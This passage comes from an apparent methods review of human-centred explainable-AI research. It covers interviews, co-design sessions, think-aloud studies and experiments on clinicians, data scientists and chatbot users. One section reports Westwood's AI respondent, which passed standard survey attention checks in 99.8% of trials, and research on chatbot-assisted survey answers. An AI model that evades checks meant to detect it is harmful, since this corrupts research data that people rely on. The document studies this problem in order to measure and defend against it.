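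Kim and colleagues defend interviews by arguing that researchers who run experiments decide in advance what an explanation is for. In a typical experiment, participants see the AI's answer with an explanation and either accept or reject the answer. A participant who wanted to take a clearer photograph after reading the explanation would be unable to, or would be counted as having rejected the answer. Researchers are unlikely to add that option until a user tells them about it, which is one reason to hold interviews before a larger study.

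The argument is weaker for learning, because experimenters had already studied it. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, by Goyal and colleagues and by Pazzani and colleagues, in which explanations helped non-experts learn to tell bird species apart. The interviews added evidence that some users of a real app want explanations for this purpose.

An experiment could test both uses. Researchers could randomly assign Merlin users to receive explanations, a page of photography tips or only the identifications. They could then compare how often Merlin correctly identified the birds in each group's new photographs, and how many birds people could name a month later without the app. Results from the tips group would show whether people need an explanation of the AI to take better photographs.

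## Design sessions and an experiment with clinicians choosing antidepressants

Maia Jacobs and colleagues ran an experiment on how AI recommendations affect clinicians' choice of antidepressants, then held design sessions to learn what clinicians wanted from such a tool. Researchers often work in the opposite order, interviewing users before running an experiment. Jacobs and colleagues published both studies in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Because the two studies concern the same decision, readers can easily see what each method leaves out.

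Choosing an antidepressant is hard because patients differ in symptoms and in the side effects they can tolerate. According to the systematic review *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*, clinicians still choose mostly by trial and error, and only about 42 to 53% of patients respond to treatment.

### Seventeen patients on paper

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, analysed the online answers of 220 clinicians, of whom 195 were psychiatrists and 18 worked in primary care. Each clinician chose antidepressants for 17 short patient descriptions. Five had no recommendation, and 12 had one that was said to be from a machine-learning model. The researchers had made up the recommendations so that two out of three were correct.

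Five academic specialists with an average of 26 years in practice set the right answers by rating 24 antidepressants for each patient as best (1), fair (0.5) or worst (0). The most common rating became the drug's score for that patient. A correct recommendation was a drug that scored 1, and a wrong recommendation was one that scored 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The screen listed five drugs, and only the top one changed when the recommendation was wrong.

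The table gives the clinicians' average scores. Without a recommendation, they scored 0.357.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: a note that recommendations were based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features: four items from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the AI | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules: relevant prescribing advice, such as favouring sedating drugs for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |
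| All of these together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices with a wrong recommendation than with none (*p* = 0.0018), and correct recommendations did not significantly improve their choices. Over all 12 cases with a recommendation, they scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored without one. They would have scored 0.667 if they had accepted every recommendation.

By the specialists' scoring, clinicians lost much more by not following good advice than they lost to bad advice, although Jacobs and colleagues emphasise the danger of overreliance. Accepting every correct recommendation would have raised clinicians' score on those cases from 0.384 to 1, while wrong recommendations lowered their score by about 0.06 on half as many cases.

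The researchers also conclude that explanations can make overreliance worse, because clinicians scored significantly lower when they saw wrong recommendations with features than when they saw no recommendation (*p* = 0.004). But that comparison combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the bad advice. The effect of the explanation alone is the difference between the scores for wrong recommendations with features (0.262) and with no explanation (0.298), which was not significant. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. It does show that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from bad advice.

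The clinicians' scores were also surprisingly low. Someone who always chose a drug that the specialists considered fair would have scored 0.5. Perhaps ordinary practice differs from the views of five academics, all from the northeastern United States. Some participants may also have answered carelessly. The researchers recruited participants over two days through social media and personal referrals, offered a $20 gift card as payment, and do not report checking for careless answers. The 45 people who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as someone picking at random from the 24 drugs. Yet more familiar participants tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

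*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that AI advice can lead to better choices of life-saving treatment in emergencies, even when some of the advice is wrong.

### Fourteen clinicians and two prototypes

In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues focused on primary care, where most treatment for depression in the United States begins. They ran co-design sessions, in which future users help to shape a tool while researchers can still change it. Ten clinicians from one academic medical centre took part in the first round and eight in the second, including four who had taken part in the first.

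Each session was a 30-minute video call. In the first round, the researchers met one or two clinicians at a time. They spent half the session on how clinicians currently choose a drug and the other half on mock-ups for an invented patient. The mock-ups showed a "dropout" score for the risk that the patient would soon stop treatment and a "stability" score for the chance of staying on the same drug for at least three months.

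| First mock-up | Clinicians' reactions | Second prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Chart of the features behind the scores | Seemed random and did not help them decide what to do | A link to a page on how the developers had validated the model |
| Dropout score | Useful, but some did not know how to act on it | The score compared with other patients' scores, and next steps such as an earlier follow-up visit |
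| Stability score | Might lead them to neglect a patient who was suffering from side effects | Left out |
| Drug recommendations based on medical records | Records do not include what the patient wants to avoid | A table comparing drugs, with symptoms that clinician and patient could add or remove |

The researchers were surprised that clinicians rarely brought up trust. When asked, the clinicians said they had no time during an appointment to decide whether to trust each recommendation. (Primary care appointments in the United States last about 20 minutes on average.) They said they would instead decide once whether to use the tool, based on clinical trials, a medical society's endorsement or colleagues' experience.

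In the second round, clinicians tried out the new prototype. They liked being able to change the symptoms and asked for other factors, such as pregnancy and suicidal thoughts. But they were confused when the output contradicted guidelines or their own experience. One was surprised that a seemingly healthy middle-aged patient had a high dropout risk. Another saw a favourable rating for nortriptyline, a drug they would rarely consider even as a third choice. Clinicians often abandoned such recommendations. In these cases they did want an explanation, preferably one that named causes they could act on. Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose explanations that clinicians can open when they need them, and that show why the AI departs from the guidelines.

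The second round only weakly supports the first, although Jacobs and colleagues treat it as partial validation because many of the same themes came up. Half the second group had helped to inspire the changes, and people tend to like a design they had a hand in. All the participants worked at the same medical centre, and the researchers applied their labels from the first round to the new transcripts. Sessions with clinicians from another hospital, who had never seen the first version, would have been a better check.

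### What the experiment had held fixed

The online experiment left out most of what the primary care clinicians talked about. Its participants had no patients waiting and none to consult. The researchers also told them that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a general opinion of the AI's accuracy. This makes the answers easier to compare, but it rules out the one-time decision to trust a tool, which clinicians described in the sessions.

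The researchers let specialists define the right answer, so the AI could never be right when it disagreed with them. A useful tool might sometimes make better recommendations than the guidelines, for instance by using a pattern found in thousands of medical records. The clinicians in the sessions struggled most with recommendations that might be of this kind. To study them, researchers would need to know how patients fared on each drug.

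Patient preferences are a problem for any fixed answer. Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, describe an invented patient, Emma, with these predicted chances on two drugs:

| | Remission | Sexual side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Sertraline | 46% | 25% |
| Bupropion | 39% | 5% |

Their prototype combines such figures into a weighted average. In a simplified version with one side effect, let *w* be the importance of remission relative to avoiding that side effect:

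score = (*w* × chance of remission + chance of avoiding the side effect) / (*w* + 1)

If both matter equally (*w* = 1), bupropion scores 0.67 and sertraline about 0.61. If remission matters four times as much, sertraline scores 0.52 and bupropion 0.50. Sertraline scores higher once *w* exceeds about 2.9. Bupropion could therefore be the right or wrong choice for Emma depending on what she cares about, and the patient descriptions in the 2021 experiment didn't include such preferences.

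Kleinerman and colleagues tested whether doctors want to set these weights themselves. In 2022, they had 22 physicians use three versions of the prototype, each with a different patient. One version showed only the probabilities, one used weights chosen by three senior psychiatrists, and one had sliders for the physician to adjust. Physicians rated the sliders most useful, at 4.18 out of 5, followed by the fixed weights at 3.41 and the probabilities alone at 3.27. One psychiatrist objected that weighing outcomes was the work psychiatrists should do, while a primary care doctor preferred the fixed weights because "it felt like magic".

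The physicians also chose a drug before and after using each version. The reported percentages imply that they changed their choice in 6 of 18 recorded cases with the sliders, 5 of 19 with the probabilities and 3 of 19 with the fixed weights. These numbers are too small to show that the sliders had more influence. People's own reports of such changes can be unreliable. Physicians said they had changed their initial choice in 33 of 66 cases, but the prototype recorded only 14 changes. It had no initial choice on record in ten cases, and even changes in all ten would bring the total to only 24. Kleinerman and colleagues did not score the choices against a right answer, so we don't know whether the changes were improvements.

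### Workshops on what colleagues did

Clinicians who attend a session alone or in pairs have little chance to learn from colleagues. In the first round, one clinician was unsure what to do differently about a patient with a high dropout score, while another knew that the practice's pharmacists sometimes follow up with patients by phone. In a larger group, colleagues can share such knowledge during the session. They can also disagree, which shows researchers where a single design will not suit everyone.

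In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Liao and colleagues held four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies. Participants read short scenarios about AI in sales, hiring, healthcare and cybersecurity, drew mock-ups of screens, and discussed what they would like to know about other users of the same AI. The researchers called the resulting idea the "4W": who did what with the AI's recommendation, when, and why. It resembles the clinicians' wish to rely on colleagues' experience.

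The researchers turned this into a speculative scenario, meaning a realistic picture of a system that does not exist. They refined it in four pilot studies, then showed it to 29 people in individual interviews. Each interviewee played a salesperson setting a price for a customer. Interviewees saw the AI's recommended price of $100 and the features it was based on, named their own price, and rated their confidence. The interviewer then revealed how three colleagues had handled earlier recommendations. One of them, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer.

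After seeing the colleagues' decisions, 26 of the 29 interviewees lowered their price. The average price fell from $110.70 to $73.80, and average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10. Interviewees valued the colleagues' comments because they contained facts missing from the AI's data, such as the effect of the pandemic on a customer, and showed what the company would accept. One interviewee trusted the AI less but said, "I am more confident in myself."

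Everyone saw the same information in the same order and there was no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from getting a second chance to think. Interviewees may also have copied the director. The standard deviation of their prices fell from $57.20 to $15.80, as one would expect whether they had learned something useful or followed the group. There was no correct price, so the study can't distinguish the two. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings "formative instead of evaluative", meaning they are intended to guide a design rather than judge it. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) later says that social context can help people make better decisions, but these interviews are not enough to establish that.

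The interviewees worried about groupthink. Most salespeople were happy to show names and photographs, but many people in healthcare and government services had privacy concerns. Others pointed out that busy doctors might not bother to write comments for their colleagues. Ehsan and colleagues heard these objections in private conversations, and some people might not have raised them in front of their co-workers.

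Workshops can hide disagreement in this way, especially if a senior or talkative person speaks first. The account of the four workshops describes how the ideas converged on the 4W, but not who proposed them or what the groups rejected, so it is hard to tell whether 21 people agreed or a few persuaded the rest. Facilitators can reduce this risk by having everyone write or draw their ideas before the discussion and by recording the ones the group drops.

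The facilitator's question can also determine the answer. Ehsan and colleagues asked participants what they wanted to see about other users, and participants predictably proposed ways of showing other users' decisions. If the researchers had asked what would help them judge a recommendation, some might have requested the AI's past error rate or a phone number for an expert. The workshops worked well for finding out what information about colleagues to display, but they provide little evidence that people would choose it over other kinds of help.

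### From users' reasoning to a tested explanation

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared a design based on users' ideas with an existing one. Both were meant to explain why an AI had classified an online product review as genuine or fake. First, they interviewed ten people and asked them to think aloud while judging reviews. Participants tended to believe short, plainly worded reviews and those that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions and repeated urging to buy.

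The researchers put these cues into written instructions that told ChatGPT to classify a review, name at least two or three cues, and say how a person would interpret each one. ChatGPT then followed a second set of instructions to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". Parts of the final design can therefore be traced back to what people said in the interviews, which is much harder when researchers go from a workshop to a design through discussion alone.

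Naveed and colleagues then showed 166 online participants six reviews, each with the new written explanation next to one that only highlighted words. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). They preferred the written explanations on every measure, with averages of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. The correlation between satisfaction and understandability was about 0.99, so participants seem to have given one overall verdict.

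This is strong evidence that people preferred the written explanations, but it doesn't show that the interviews improved them, since almost any fluent paragraph might have beaten a set of highlighted words. To test that, Naveed and colleagues would have needed a third explanation, written by ChatGPT without the cues from the interviews. They also didn't measure whether participants could tell fake reviews from genuine ones, and ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so participants had no wrong answers to catch.

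Building explanations from what users already believe is also risky. One of the ten interviewees had taken a fake review for a real one because of its plain English and repeated words, and later realised that fake reviews are not always long and polished. An explanation that called a review genuine because it was short and simple would have appealed to the same mistaken belief. Naveed and colleagues did not design the explanations to reproduce how the AI classified reviews, so users could not rely on them to reveal such an error. An experiment could test this by including fake reviews that fit people's idea of a genuine one, having the AI misclassify some of them, and comparing how often people accept the wrong answer with each kind of explanation.

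## Data scientists studied by interview, observation and survey

Naveed and colleagues used interviews to write an explanation, but interviews can also supply the problems for a test. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked data scientists what goes wrong in their work, planted those problems in a dataset, and watched other data scientists look for them with the help of explanations. They then surveyed a larger group to check their observations. Data scientists often use explanations to check a model before anyone else relies on it, so the mistakes they miss can reach everyone who uses the model. The study predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

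### Six problems from six interviews

Kaur and colleagues interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company for about 40 minutes each and identified six common problems through thematic analysis. For the next stage, they used a public dataset based on the 1994 US census. The dataset lists each person's age, education and job, and whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers altered the data and trained models on it to predict who had a high income.

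| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Replaced the age of 10% of high earners with the average age, 38 | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Used several names for one kind of job, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 |
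| Redundant columns | Included education twice, under two names | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked for improvements based on explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |

An observer watching a data scientist work on her own project sees the problems she finds but usually can't tell which ones she misses. Researchers can solve this by planting the problems themselves. However, the test is only as good as the list of planted problems, which came from six people at one company. Kaur and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, though they say it agrees with earlier research.

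### Eleven people and a notebook

The second stage was a contextual inquiry with 11 data scientists, each of whom worked in a notebook, a document that combines code with its output. It contained the data, a trained model and one of two explanation tools, chosen at random:

- **GAM plots.** A generalised additive model (GAM) makes a prediction by adding up a separate effect for each input. Each effect depends on a single input, so a plot can show it in full, for example as a curve of how age changes the prediction.
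- **SHAP.** This software package explains the predictions of other models with Shapley values, which the loan study also used. It can plot the values for one person or combine many people's values to show which inputs matter most overall.

Six people used the GAM and five used SHAP. The SHAP group had a different kind of model, built from decision trees, but the two models were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%). Participants explored the notebook with a printed tutorial beside them, then answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems.

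The 11 participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. This average also overstates how well they found problems in the data, because 18 of the 29 successes in the table came from the two problems that were in the questions instead. Asking whether a 1994 model would work today nearly reveals the problem. Participants had 44 chances between them to notice the four problems hidden in the data, and did so 11 times. Only one person noticed the duplicate job categories.

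Participants were nevertheless confident that they understood the plots, with an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. They could have read the plots correctly and still missed what was wrong with the data. One participant saw that being 38 raised the predicted income more than any other age and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another ran a statistical test on the ages, got the same result as SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" The test could not have exposed the problem, because it used the same false ages as the model.

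In both cases the plot correctly showed that the model had learned to associate the age of 38 with high incomes, but the participants mistakenly accepted this as a fact about people. Scoring alone would have recorded two missed problems. Watching the participants showed that one had noticed the oddity but did not pursue it, while the other had investigated and been reassured.

One participant's reason for trusting the tools was that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others used the tools too little, including one who lost faith in SHAP after failing to understand how it calculated its scores. Scores on a trust questionnaire rose only slightly, from 3.70 before the session to 3.90 after it.

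Kaur and colleagues concluded that most participants trusted the tools too much because of their visualisations. The sessions can't establish that the visualisations were the cause, because every participant had them. Participants might have missed the duplicate categories without them too. They were also mostly unfamiliar with the census data and had nothing at stake. A data scientist who had worked with a company's records for a year might wonder at once why so many customers were 38.

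### An experiment inside a survey

The third stage tested part of this conclusion. Kaur and colleagues call it a survey, but the online questionnaire also contained a preregistered randomised experiment. The researchers assigned participants to the GAM or SHAP and to normal or scrambled explanations. In the scrambled versions, they rearranged the input names so that the least influential inputs appeared most important, and vice versa. These plots looked as professional as the real ones but were wrong about the model, much like the placebo explanations in the Airbnb study. If professional-looking plots were enough to produce confidence, both versions should have produced the same amount.

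The researchers received responses from 253 people and removed those who had typed gibberish or given the same text for every answer. That left 197, with 46 to 51 in each of the four groups. Participants took about 44 minutes on average and received a $20 gift card.

The survey used the same altered data, models and tools as the earlier stages. Participants could not run code, so they saw the output of commands that people in the notebook sessions had commonly run. But only one of the six problems, the false ages, had its own block of questions, so the survey can't show how many data scientists would overlook the duplicate job categories.

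People who saw scrambled explanations were less confident that the model was reasonable (*p* < 0.001). What the plots showed therefore affected confidence, which corrects the impression from the notebook sessions that the mere presence of plots produced it. The presence of plots may also increase confidence, but the survey could not measure this because every group saw plots.

Scrambling the explanations did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or how often they voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the tool. Across all four groups, about two thirds thought the model was ready, 14% were neutral and 18% gave it a low rating. Scrambling did lower people's average confidence in the model, which was the same in both versions, but they did not rate the scrambled explanations as significantly less reasonable than the normal ones.

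Some of the written answers suggest why the deployment ratings held up. One participant would have deployed the model because its performance figures looked good, which is a defensible reason, since wrong labels on a plot do not make a model less accurate. A rating of readiness for deployment is therefore a weak test of whether someone noticed a bad explanation. The survey was also small. About 100 people saw normal explanations and about 100 saw scrambled ones, so it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. Few participants voiced suspicion, so a difference in suspicion was even harder to detect.

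The opposite risk is that some significant results are due to chance. The researchers planned five comparisons for each of eight outcomes and did not adjust for making 40 in total. About two would look significant even if nothing had an effect. The drop in confidence in the model is too large to dismiss as chance. However, its published statistic implies about 105 participants instead of 197, which may be a misprint.

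In the survey, participants who were more confident that they understood the charts read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But the reading questions were fairly simple, such as which input ranked third on a chart. When participants had to explain what the scores on the charts meant, at most 6% gave an accurate description for any type of chart, and about half showed no understanding. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding.

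More experienced participants gave lower deployment ratings. Kaur and colleagues also report a "strong" negative correlation between experience and confidence that the explanations were reasonable, but the correlation is −0.17, so experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in confidence between participants.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared work done with and without interpretability tools, a comparison missing from the earlier notebook sessions and survey. The 119 participants all worked with machine learning. With the tools, they spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. This preregistered result makes it more likely that the tools contributed to the problems missed in 2020. The time saved might justify the loss of accuracy in a first look at a dataset, but not when approving a model for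 use in a hospital.

### Why novices outscored experts

Observation can also help researchers interpret a puzzling test score. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists in sessions of a little over an hour. Participants thought aloud as they examined data on Titanic passengers, a model that predicted who survived, and SHAP plots that explained the model. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions about the data, the model and the plots. Novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%, and the two groups were about equally confident.

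The recordings suggest that novices scored higher because their way of working suited the test, rather than because experience makes people worse at reading explanations. Novices spent 12% of the session on the SHAP tutorial, compared with 9% for experts, then studied the plots one by one and memorised details. Experts typically examined one plot of each kind and skimmed the rest. They wanted to know the purpose of the analysis, and some wrote their own code to check a pattern. Many of the test questions were about what particular plots showed, which favoured the novices. The test did not measure whether someone would question the data, which researchers had tried to find out in the 2020 notebook sessions.

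The difference could also be due to chance. It amounts to two thirds of one question, and the reported spread of scores is compatible with a true difference anywhere from a 21-point lead for novices to an 8-point lead for experts. Naqvi and colleagues write that the scores result from "different analytic styles more so than ability", but 23 participants are too few to show that. The researchers could have checked whether the experts who read the plots closely scored as well as the novices.

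Not all the recordings fit the idea that novices remembered the plots better. One novice wrongly recalled a plot as showing that men were more likely to survive, and used this to judge a prediction. Another novice correctly read that women were more likely to survive.

The qualitative comparison is more convincing than the scores. Three researchers labelled the transcripts before considering which participants were experts, so their expectations had less chance to influence the labels. They found that novices tended to accept SHAP's output as true, while experts often set it aside. Several experts wrongly blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model, and only two recognised that the plots had helped to reveal those problems. All the participants were between 21 and 30, so experts with decades of practice might behave differently.

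### Four hundred high scores

These 23 people came from the team's second round of recruitment. In the first, Naqvi and colleagues advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and gave volunteers an established 31-question test of AI knowledge. The team received 400 responses with high scores, but found in interviews that most of these participants knew much less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. It therefore discarded the whole first round.

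For the second round, the researchers recruited through university newsletters, professional groups and personal contacts. Participants kept their cameras on, shared their screens and described their experience before starting the task. Of 290 people who responded, 108 qualified and 23 completed the study.

Previous research had validated the knowledge test, but it measures a person's knowledge only if that person answers the questions. Selecting people by their scores can make the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 people answer an advertisement and 100 of them pass the test with a chatbot's help. If 50 of the other 900 pass without help, two thirds of those who qualify have used a chatbot. A study that recruits rare specialists this way can end up with mostly unsuitable participants even if few people cheat.

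The filter in the 2020 survey would not have caught chatbot answers, because chatbots don't write gibberish. Other common filters are also weak. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading. This shows that an AI can complete a survey undetected, but not how often that happens.

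In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the threat is overstated because passing one survey is much easier than keeping up a credible account on a platform that monitors its members over time. They also distinguish autonomous agents from people who ask a chatbot for help with their answers. Naqvi and colleagues seem to have encountered such people, not autonomous agents. One of Westwood's critics works for the recruitment platform Prolific, and another used to advise it.

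### How common AI answers are

Several recent studies have tried to measure the use of AI to answer online surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each of two platforms and looked for those who copied its questions and pasted in long answers. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran a set of AI-detection tests on seven platforms and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that Prolific funded and carried out on 13 survey companies, using its own detection tool.

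Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues came closest to observing the behaviour directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all of whom used ChatGPT at least weekly, to the workers' records of 712,930 completed studies.

| Source | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
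| Xu and Malkin | People who pasted in answers or admitted using AI | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% |
| Retraction Watch | Responses flagged as probably not human | 16% | under 1% (12 companies) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT supplied or shaped an answer | not studied | 1% (Prolific) |

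Mechanical Turk had the worst results in every study that included it, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The apartment and meal experiments recruited participants there, but before ChatGPT existed. The other figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Tests for autonomous agents may miss a participant who asks a chatbot about one question, and pasted text may come from a participant's own notes. In-person participants failed the AI tests 2.4% of the time, and the 6% rate on Prolific was not significantly higher.

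The 1% figure rests on the best evidence, but it may be too low. It covers only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. It is also an average over all kinds of studies, and ChatGPT use was more likely in studies that took longer and paid more, as many experiments on explanations do. About half of the submissions with AI help involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so multiple-choice tests of understanding are vulnerable too. Although 68% of the workers had used AI help at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases.

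### What AI answers do to a result

How much harm this does depends on who uses AI and when. Suppose a share *s* of each group in an experiment passes on a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot answers in the same way whichever explanation the group sees. Then:

observed difference = (1 − *s*) × true difference

If 10% of participants do this, a true difference of 0.40 standard deviations shrinks to 0.36, which matches a simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite. If 84% do, the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, it would shrink to about 0.06, and almost any experiment would miss it.

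The result can be more misleading if one explanation leads more people to use a chatbot than another. For example, people might score 60% on a test with a clear explanation and 50% with a confusing one, while a chatbot scores 100%. If 5% of the first group and 25% of the second use the chatbot, the groups average 62% and 62.5%, and the confusing explanation looks as good as the clear one. Random assignment does not prevent this, because participants decide whether to use AI after the researchers have assigned them.

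In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of other respondents. The suspected users may have used AI for the written answers and answered the rest without reading carefully. Researchers therefore can't assume that AI help raises test scores, or correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

Asking participants not to use AI is easy but may have little effect. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked for suspected AI use, and four of the 50 they didn't ask. That difference could easily be due to chance. Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI was less useful, since nobody on Prolific admitted to it. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Many others gave careless answers, such as "yes" to a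 question that asked for an explanation.

Supervised sessions are more reliable but limit the size of a study. Naqvi and colleagues watched 23 people closely, while the 2020 survey reached 197 without watching anyone. Researchers could compromise by running a large survey and then interviewing a random sample of respondents by video about their answers. If many of them could not explain what they had written, the researchers would know not to trust the other survey answers.

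Banning AI also makes a study less realistic if the participants normally work with it. A data scientist who asks a chatbot about an odd spike at age 38 may discover the false ages or get a plausible reason to ignore them. Researchers could study this by randomly giving some participants a chatbot and recording what they ask it, while supervising the others to make sure they work without one.

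## A think-aloud study followed by an experiment on chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. This gave the researchers ideas about which parts of a chatbot's answers influence people, which they then tested in an experiment with 308 others. Sunnie Kim, who had led the Merlin interviews, also led this work. The data date from mid-2024, and the model was GPT-4o, which newer models have long since surpassed.

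The explanations in both studies are the supporting details a chatbot adds to its answer. These details may not reflect how the model arrived at the answer.

### Sixteen people and three questions

Each participant joined a video call for about an hour and answered three questions: a general one (such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo), one about health or law, and one in mathematics. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it provided, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

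ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in one case it gave no answer. Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 right answers and 9 of the 13 wrong ones. They were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted (6.15 out of 7) as in the right ones (5.97).

Participants then retried the same questions with a list of suggested follow-up messages, such as a request for sources or "I think you are wrong. Try again". Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, while their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The other three answers went from wrong to right, but in two of them ChatGPT had given the right answer this time. Longer conversations seem to have made people more confident but not much more accurate.

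Even if the 13 cases were independent, 9 out of 13 would be compatible with a true overreliance rate from 39% to 91%. Kim and colleagues used these sessions only to find features of ChatGPT's answers worth testing.

### From transcripts to conditions

The first author labelled the transcripts and refined the labels with the rest of the team. Three features stood out as influencing whether participants relied on an answer.

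| Feature | In the think-aloud sessions | In the experiment | What the experiment left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | ChatGPT gave supporting details by default, and participants used them to judge its answers | The same answer with or without a paragraph of support | Explanations that people request or challenge |
| Sources | Participants often had to ask for them, and some then discovered mistakes | The same answer with or without three links | Broken or irrelevant links, which had lowered confidence |
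| Inconsistencies | ChatGPT contradicted itself within an answer or changed its answer when asked again | Contradictions that happened to occur within an explanation | Contradictions between one answer and the next |

One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the mistake and got the question right. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly in 11 cases where ChatGPT had been wrong, and had checked sources in 7 of them.

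That makes sources a promising feature to test, but it doesn't establish that they help. Careful people may be more likely both to open links and to catch mistakes. The researchers had also suggested asking for sources, in a list of messages they gave participants. ChatGPT supplied sources in 17 cases before participants saw the list and in 30 cases afterwards.

In the think-aloud sessions, nine of the 16 participants took at least some of ChatGPT's explanations as a description of how it had reached its answer. The experiment did not vary or measure this belief, so it can't show whether the belief makes people more likely to follow a wrong answer.

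A think-aloud round can also reveal problems with a planned experiment. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested a fact-checking task on five people before running it with 208. (Sun later included the study in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).) The first three people judged claims true or false with no time limit. They read the evidence documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the choice to "Use AI Prediction" or "Do more research" and allowed five minutes per claim. The next two people paid more attention to the AI.

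This made the task better for comparing explanations, but less like one in which people are free to ignore the AI. If people disregard an AI's explanation when they have the evidence in front of them, that is an important finding about explanations, but the revised experiment could no longer measure how often they do.

### Eight kinds of answer

Kim and colleagues ran their experiment on Prolific in August 2024. Participants answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a reply from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with sources, which made eight kinds of reply (a 2 × 2 × 2 design).

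Every participant saw one reply of each kind, so the comparisons are within-subjects. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and the kind of reply paired with each one, so a hard question was as likely to appear with an explanation as without one.

The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. They deleted the supporting text to make the versions without explanations. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and led to real and relevant pages. The researchers preregistered the experiment, but they predicted only that the three factors would have effects, not the direction of those effects.

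The table gives the share of questions that participants answered correctly.

| What Theta's reply contained | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

When Theta was wrong, every incorrect answer matched its own, so overreliance ranged from 68.2% with sources alone to 82.8% with an explanation alone.

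Explanations moved people towards Theta's answer whether or not it was right. When the answer was right and had no sources, an explanation raised people's accuracy by 11 points (*p* < 0.001). When the answer was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy by 4.6 points without sources and by 8.7 points with them. Kim and colleagues did not report a separate test of either drop. Each percentage is based on 308 answers, so the 4.6-point drop could easily be due to chance, but the 8.7-point drop is less likely to be.

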